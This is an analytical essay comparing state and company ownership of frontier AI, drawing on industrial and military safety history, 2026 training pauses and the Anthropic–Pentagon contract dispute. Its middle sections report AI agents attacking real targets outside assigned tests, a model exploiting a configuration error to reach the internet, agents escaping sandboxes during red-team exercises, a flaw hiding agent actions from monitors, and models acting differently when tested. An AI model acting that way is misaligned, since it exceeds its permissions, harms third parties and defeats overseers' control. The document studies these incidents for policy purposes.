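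BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and costing BP more than $60 billion. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and each extra day cost around $1 million. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them. Every worker had the formal right to stop the job, but nobody used it in time. The federal agency in charge of safety also collected royalties on the companies' oil, and the government broke it up after the spill.

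Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

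### Causes shared by states and companies

| Possible cause | State example | Private example | A case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent regulator | Weapons plants | 737 MAX | Navy reactors, whose managers police themselves |
| Little liability | Weapons plants | Bhopal | Deepwater Horizon, which cost BP a fortune |
| Secrecy | Sverdlovsk | 737 MAX | Navy reactors, whose designs are classified |
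| Production pressure | Destroyer collisions | Deepwater Horizon | Reactors sold to independent producers |
| Nobody with the power to stop work | Destroyer collisions | 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon, where every worker had that power on paper |

Investigators look for these faults after a disaster, and probably find them because they are common even among safe operators. The cases show how each fault can cause harm, but not how much it raises the risk.

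*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper on American nuclear power, found that reactors went on to have fewer reportable safety events when regulators had taken longer to review their operating licences. The result held under many different controls. The reviewers may have caught problems, or the companies that put up with a long review may have been more careful to begin with.

A regulator that also promotes an industry may be reluctant to slow it down. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until Congress split it in 1974. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became the safety regulator, while a separate agency developed nuclear power. That agency, which became part of the Department of Energy, also took over the weapons plants and continued to regulate them itself. Rothwell adds that a fast-changing industry and a series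 of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's staff. The same could easily happen to an AI regulator.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now less independent than it was. An executive order, described in the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, requires it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy as well as the dangers. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* discusses a court ruling that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies. It is too early to know whether these changes will make reactors less safe.

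The Navy's reactors seem to be an exception, because the programme largely regulates itself. A federal rule, which Lexaris reproduces, has the head of Naval Reactors issue notices of violation to the programme's contractors. This can work if the head cares more about safety than about output, as Rickover did, but an outsider would have trouble noticing if a successor did not. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had leaked a tiny amount of slightly radioactive water for up to two years before the Navy noticed.

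Companies can also police one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Wolak and Taylor attribute the industry's success in managing risk partly to the institute's monitoring and the strong incentives it creates. The institute's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and civilian plants have hired many people the Navy trained, so the civilian and naval safety records are not independent.

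The five causes can compensate for one another. Independent power producers were under strong pressure to produce, but a regulator could shut them down, which made an unsafe plant unprofitable. BP expected to save money for each day it finished sooner, and the only people who could have stopped the job that evening were under the same pressure to finish. A right to stop work is therefore most useful when held by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the schedule.

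### AI models that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests, in which they were supposed to attack only practice targets. OpenAI later reported further cases in which its agents got around restrictions, and both companies paused some of their work. The British government's AI Security Institute found that an unreleased OpenAI model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. The institute ran those tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

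These incidents resemble some of the older accidents. As with the Army's anthrax, an outsider noticed the problem first. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, announced the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The incident counts don't show that OpenAI is more reckless than Anthropic, or that companies are more reckless than governments. Developers rarely publish how many tests they run, so there is no equivalent of reactor-years with which to calculate a rate. A developer that tests hacking ability more often, or gives its models more freedom, will have more incidents even if it is equally careful. One that searches its records more thoroughly will also find more. Some of Anthropic's incidents were months old when it disclosed them.

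The British results are even weaker evidence about states as owners, because the institute was testing a company's model. In the same tests, the new OpenAI model attacked forbidden targets several times as often as an older one did, and because the tester was the same, the difference came from the model. Armed forces have published no similar record of how AI agents behave in their own tests. They may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or classified what they found.

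A fairer test would give the same model the same tasks and permissions at a company and a government agency, and count its unauthorised actions per thousand runs. An outside body would need to check both sets of records and measure how quickly each organisation noticed and stopped incidents, since that speed depends much more on the organisation than on the model.

### A military AI project

The Navy's reactors show that armed forces can handle dangerous technology safely. They don't show that an AI project would be equally safe, because a reactor is much easier to control than a frontier AI model. Engineers understand the physics of reactors, the Navy uses a small number of designs for decades, and instruments can shut a reactor down when it exceeds a set limit. AI developers replace their best models every few months and don't yet have a measurement that would show that a model was about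 to disobey instructions. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test.

A secret AI project with a deadline and no outside inspector would have the same weaknesses as the weapons plants, and the people it put at risk might not learn of an accident for decades. Hegseth's Pentagon board is a step in this direction, because its job is to speed projects up and it can waive testing rules to do so. Under Rickover, by contrast, the person responsible for safety could overrule people who wanted to go faster.

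Congress could give a military AI project a safety chief with a long fixed term, control over hiring and the power to stop a training run. That would copy much of what seems to have worked for the Navy, although nobody can separate the effect of its rules from that of Rickover's unusual personality.

Taking care over safety might not even lose the project its lead. The first American nuclear submarine sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, about three and a half years before the first Soviet one, and the Soviet navy, which rushed, had the fatal reactor accidents. But Rickover's program was years ahead of its rival, whereas the leading AI developers are usually ahead by weeks.

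## Which owner would hold back for safety

An owner holds back for safety only if it is willing and able to. A company's leaders may fear a disaster but be unable to wait, because a rival would overtake them or their money would run out. A government years ahead could easily wait, but might see no reason to.

### Delaying a release and halting training

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. An owner can halt either stage, limit its own staff's use of the finished model, or delay selling it.

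An owner that delays releasing a model loses sales immediately but keeps the model out of criminals' hands. The owner can still use the model in-house, so its research need not slow down and the model can still misbehave there. AI agents carried out the break-ins of 2026 during developers' own tests, so later releases would not have prevented them.

Halting training delays the next system and any danger it would pose inside the company. The company loses no sales at first, and a halt could even help if it is short of chips. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its customers were using Astra so heavily, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position could move some chips from a halted training run to serving its customers. It would lose sales later,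 when its next model came out late.

### What a long lead makes possible

If the leader stops for six weeks and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks by six weeks. A leader that was two months ahead would have about two weeks left, while one that was two years ahead would still have most of its lead.

Slowing down gradually doesn't get around this. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and starts working at half speed. Its rivals gain half a month on it every month and catch up after 18 months. In that time the leader does nine months' worth of work, so it gains nine extra months, the length of its lead. It would gain the same nine months at any reduced speed, as long as its rivals keep theirs. Rivals that learn by copying the leader would slow down too, and the leader could then take longer.

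A leader might still use its lead to go faster. It may not know how far ahead it is if its rivals hide their best models. It can also use its system to speed up its research, which lengthens its lead. If it trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals, it may think finishing first is the safest option.

In a LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley uses this last argument to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the leader builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. A leader that stops for good then lowers that chance by 20 percentage points.

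A short pause is a different bet, because the leader may still be ahead at the end of it. If *q* is the chance of losing the lead, pausing is worthwhile when it raises the leader's own 80% by more than:

*20 × q ÷ (1 − q) percentage points*

The pause would have to add only 2.2 percentage points when *q* is 10%, but 20 points when *q* is 50%, which means removing all the danger. The argument's weakness is that every developer may believe it is the one with the 80% chance. If they all do, none pauses, and at least some are wrong.

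### What companies paused in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026 with a policy under which, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar exception, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both policies make sense if a company thinks pausing alone would only give the lead to someone worse, but they release the company from its promise in a close race, when it is most tempted to cut corners.

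The table lists the main pauses that followed.

| What the company stopped | When | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | After the July attack on Hugging Face, for varying periods | A safer way to run code, then a check of each project |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
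| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test its safeguards |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs and a ban on internet access |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved by 28 September | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Enough progress on security and alignment |
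| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Before 30 November | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

#### OpenAI

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and to OpenAI's finding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure computers.

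OpenAI also adopted a rule for much smaller pauses. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

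In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the length of the pause better. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

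OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart training. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

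OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Customers soon got a replacement, so OpenAI probably lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models.

#### Anthropic

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) disclosed the company's larger delays on 30 November.

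Anthropic's six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a future model, while its pause on releases has no fixed end, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. News reports often confused the two delays. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

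Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, because models usually stay in the lead only briefly. A lead of a few months at most is hardly significant, so Anthropic also did more than its February policy required. Its written promises have been a poor guide to its conduct, since it dropped a commitment to pause and then paused anyway nine months later.

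Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. But if AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's research, two weeks without any AI would delay that research by only about a week. The actual delay is shorter because staff can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals.

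### Calls to slow down

Tech workers asked for a slowdown before their bosses did. By mid-August, more than 1,000 of them had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports. On 11 September, news came out that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies.

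Amodei took up the petition's phrase the next day in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

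Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting progress. In November he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be safe. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't.

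In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Do companies pause only after a public incident?

All of the companies' known halts to training came after the attack on Hugging Face. An open letter in March 2023 warned of risks and asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but there had been no such incident, and none of the leading developers stopped. Amodei thinks, perhaps rightly, that a pause would have made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers.

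OpenAI's August pauses are harder to classify. The finding about Astra's hacking ability was a warning of future harm and might have been enough to halt some work by itself, but we can't tell because the attack came first. The September pause began before the public knew about the model's escape, although OpenAI was already under scrutiny and disclosed the escape within days.

Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample, since Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. But the company was under some outside pressure. Its models had broken into three organisations' computers earlier in the year. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had also just declared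 that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and wanted its chips for the later stages anyway. There is some evidence that it was. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A false claim could also bring lawsuits now that the company is listed. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help settle this, but thezvi thinks AI companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies.

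Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. Nolan also reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so we can't conclude that investors were rewarding caution.

Companies have delayed *releases* without waiting for an incident. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages, finishing that November. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the early market. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also came before that summer's revelations.

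The sceptical view is wrong about releases but has so far been right about training. The sample is small, though, and it would miss any company that cancelled a dangerous training run without saying so.

### Would a state hold back?

A state that owned the leading system could order work on it to stop, and wouldn't need the system to earn money. But American leaders showed little wish to stop anyone's work in 2026. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September, while OpenAI's training had stopped, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He was talking about companies' projects, though, and might be more careful with a system he was directly responsible for.

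The day before the remark about brakes, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither side agreed to slow down, but such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, and it might make a later agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August, though the talks on testing had begun years before.

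American policy could also change. Johnson reports that the Democrats won a majority in Congress in November, after many voters turned against AI during the campaign, and that their House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

#### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. Public fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three countries had signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections. Both superpowers had hurried through a series of tests just beforehand, so at first they gave up little by pausing.

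The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. It must have prepared many of these tests during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviets did.

Rival states can therefore hold back together for years, even without a treaty. But in this case they stopped only nuclear testing. Weapons designers kept working, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. A state could likewise agree not to deploy a new AI system and still train the next one.

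#### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon therefore gave up little advantage over rivals, and might even have protected America's lead.

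The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from this programme. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The Americans were complying, but their restraint could not reassure the Soviets, who had no way to check it.

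The United States could withstand being deceived because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state that stopped developing AI while a rival secretly continued might have no comparable deterrent. We should therefore expect a state to be more willing to give up uses of AI that bring it little advantage, such as helping to make pathogens, than to give up its lead.

### What a coalition would need

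If every country able to build advanced AI belonged to one project, the members could test a system for a year and lose only a year of its benefits. This is the main safety argument for a joint monopoly, but it works only if every rival joins or the members can stop those that don't.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that democratic countries could gain this time by coordinating, without giving up the American lead. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its speed, the democracies could gain at most six to 12 months before it caught up. To get two years, they would have to slow China down, for instance by restricting its supply of chips, or persuade it to slow down too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger in practice, because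 Chinese developers would struggle to advance the state of the art themselves.

No coalition has yet owned a leading AI system, so none has held one back. The companies haven't paused together either. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. On the day he announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The two companies agreed that the industry needed limits but made separate proposals.

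Biologists once paused some of their research together, though no accident had prompted them to. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. But few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public funding, and nobody had yet invested billions of dollars in it.

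A coalition that was able to wait might still not want to. thezvi suspects that Amodei wouldn't favour an indefinite pause even if all the relevant parties joined it. Governments that had spent a trillion dollars on a joint project might be just as impatient for its benefits.

MacAskill's proposed project would need a two-thirds majority to deploy a model. If votes followed shares, the United States could block a deployment alone with its 52%. The eight smaller founders would have 15%, less than half of the one-third needed to block, so they would have to win over many of the later members to stop a deployment that Washington wanted.

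## What changes when the state is a company's customer or overseer

Companies built all the models that have led Epoch AI's index, and armed forces want to use them. The most likely owner of an AI lead is therefore a company and a state together. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed military contracts, which The Intercept had to sue to see. The company may decide who can subscribe while the government decides which weapons get the model, so whose aim prevails depends on how the model is used.

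### Customer, overseer, part owner or full owner

| State's role | What it can decide | What it can block | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which models it buys, and how it uses them within the contract | Use of a model in its own work | Make the company sell |
| Overseer | Rules on testing, security and reporting | Releases that break the rules | Choose the company's products |
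| Part owner | Whatever its votes can carry | Whatever the terms of its shares let it veto | Overrule the other owners on everything else |
| Full owner | What to train, who uses it and for what | Anything the project does | Make the staff stay |

The size of a state's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control the state has. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government's single "golden share" in US Steel brings no profit, but it lets the president block certain plant closures.

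A customer can also have great power over a company. Bostrom points out that the American government closely controls arms makers such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main buyer, and it vets their staff, restricts their exports and posts its own employees in their factories.

Anthropic depended on the Pentagon much less. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Six months of that is at most $50 million, about 0.3% of what the company took in during the first half of 2026. Losing the contract alone would not have hurt it much, so the Pentagon needed other threats.

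### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

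In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might resolve his concern about weapons but would deepen the one about surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

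Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

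Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had publicly done this to an American company, according to CGTN (2026). Yet Anthropic complained in its lawsuit that the Pentagon had also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

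### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon could still drop Anthropic by lawful means.

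The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law it applied covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system, while the law in Lin's case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage one, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

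The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could interfere with the Pentagon's work, but each is partly right. The company can't interfere with a copy of Claude already running on military computers. But it trains the next version, and that training influences what the model will refuse. A department that wants every new model within 30 days of its release will keep depending on its supplier's choices.

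Both rulings still applied at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

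Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

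### Why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses is longer than Anthropic's.

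The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's contract because its limits come from the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic wanted to choose the limits itself. The terms that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the Pentagon must follow the rules that existed when the contract was signed, even if they change later.

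### What each side wanted

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that was true, the Pentagon fought for the right to do two things it did not plan to do. It most likely wanted to make such decisions itself, which fits Hegseth's remark about a veto. It may also have wanted to be able to do these things later, or have defined mass surveillance more narrowly.

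Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a military argument for the Pentagon's position, objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander doesn't want to discover during an operation that the software won't perform a task. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes aircraft engines should have to stop using Claude in its payroll office. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation, though it was reviewing a narrower measure.

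Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Hegseth had told the company what he would do, so it probably expected to lose far more than the contract. Its stand is some of the best evidence that an AI company will give up profit for other aims, although the stand may also have helped it commercially, for instance by attracting researchers. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

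Anthropic's objections to military work were narrow, since it was willing to help with hacking and espionage. Later, on 8 October, it announced rules that bar using Claude to build targeting software or weaponise drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

### The White House Accord

The government was much less demanding as an overseer than as a customer. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence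 Force", according to Gizmodo.

The accord gives the government no power to stop a release. A company that broke its promises might still fear the president's anger, given what happened to Anthropic. But that fear is a poor substitute for a law, because a president can punish a company for criticising him as easily as for skipping a safety test.

California has put more legal pressure on the companies. Its attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November. OpenAI called the suit unfair, but it had told the state's governor in October that it would support mandatory shutdown controls and annual independent audits.

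### Bostrom's double veto

Bostrom thinks combining private ownership with government oversight could be safer than a nationalised project or a closely held company. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more publicly traded companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government could block unsafe products or halt development until the company met its standards. In return, it would promise not to seize the company.

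Other countries could help enforce that promise. For example, ten countries might each hold a digital key, and the company's data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval. Any seven could then shut the data centres down if the host broke its word, but no country could do so alone.

Bostrom argues that the model might make an extreme concentration of power less likely, partly by creating "a kind of dual veto" in which the company and the government both have significant power. Anthropic moved closer to the model when it listed its shares. But its seven founders hold most of the votes, so in practice they would control the company's veto.

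A company's veto is also weaker when the government can buy from another company. Suppose each of four companies has a 70% chance of refusing a military request, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the government finds a willing supplier 76% of the time. With only one company, it succeeds 30% of the time. In 2026 Anthropic kept its model out of two uses, but it could not control how the Pentagon used other companies' models. A sole supplier would have a stronger veto, but the government would also have more reason to override it.

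### When both want the same thing

A double veto stops a use only if the company or the state objects.

| Possible use | Company | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the best model to a rival country | Wants it | Objects | Blocked |
| Giving an unreliable model control of weapons | Objects | Wants it | Blocked |
| Discovering drugs | Wants it | Wants it | Goes ahead |
| Tracking citizens under a profitable contract | Wants it | Wants it | Goes ahead |

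Suppose a surveillance contract is worth $3 billion to the company and $2 billion to the state, but does $10 billion of harm to the people it tracks. Both sides gain by signing, and the people harmed have no veto, so the contract goes ahead despite a net loss of $5 billion.

According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA expected to pay American telephone companies $278 million in 2013 for access to their networks. Congress had already protected companies from lawsuits over their help with the warrantless surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA also relied on these companies to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That collection ended in 2015, after Snowden's leaks, a court ruling and a new law.

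Bostrom also expects a company to be more open to outside scrutiny than a secret government project. This has some support, since an AT&T technician exposed part of the surveillance in 2006, but the companies themselves kept quiet. The double veto helps when either the government or the company wants to misuse AI and the other objects, but it offers no protection if the two act together.

### Should the state own the project?

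The argument for nationalisation starts from the principle that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put it in April 2026. Blanche was defending the blacklisting and did not call for nationalisation. But if every capable company refused the Pentagon's terms, a government that followed his principle would have to compel one of them or build its own system. State ownership would also free the project from investors who want quick sales. And if the state would eventually take over a private AGI project, as Forethought expects, planning for it could prevent a hasty seizure.

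Bostrom objects that an American state project would leave the rest of the world with no ownership or influence. He also warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, making a coup easier. A president who controlled such a system would need far fewer people to cooperate. Nationalisation would also remove the company's ability to refuse. Lin's findings strengthen this worry because they suggest a government may punish a supplier for disagreeing with it in public.

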